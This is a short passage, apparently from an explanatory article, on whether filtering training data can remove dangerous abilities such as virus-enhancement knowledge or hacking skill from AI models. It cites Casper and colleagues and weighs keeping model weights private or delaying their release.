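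Filtering is most promising where a small, specialised body of knowledge is dangerous and few users need it, as with some work on enhancing viruses. Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work, because a programmer fixing a security flaw needs to understand how someone could exploit it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are so closely connected to useful ones. If it cannot, a developer whose model is dangerously good at hacking may have to keep the weights private, or delay releasing them until software companies have fixed the flaws the model can find.
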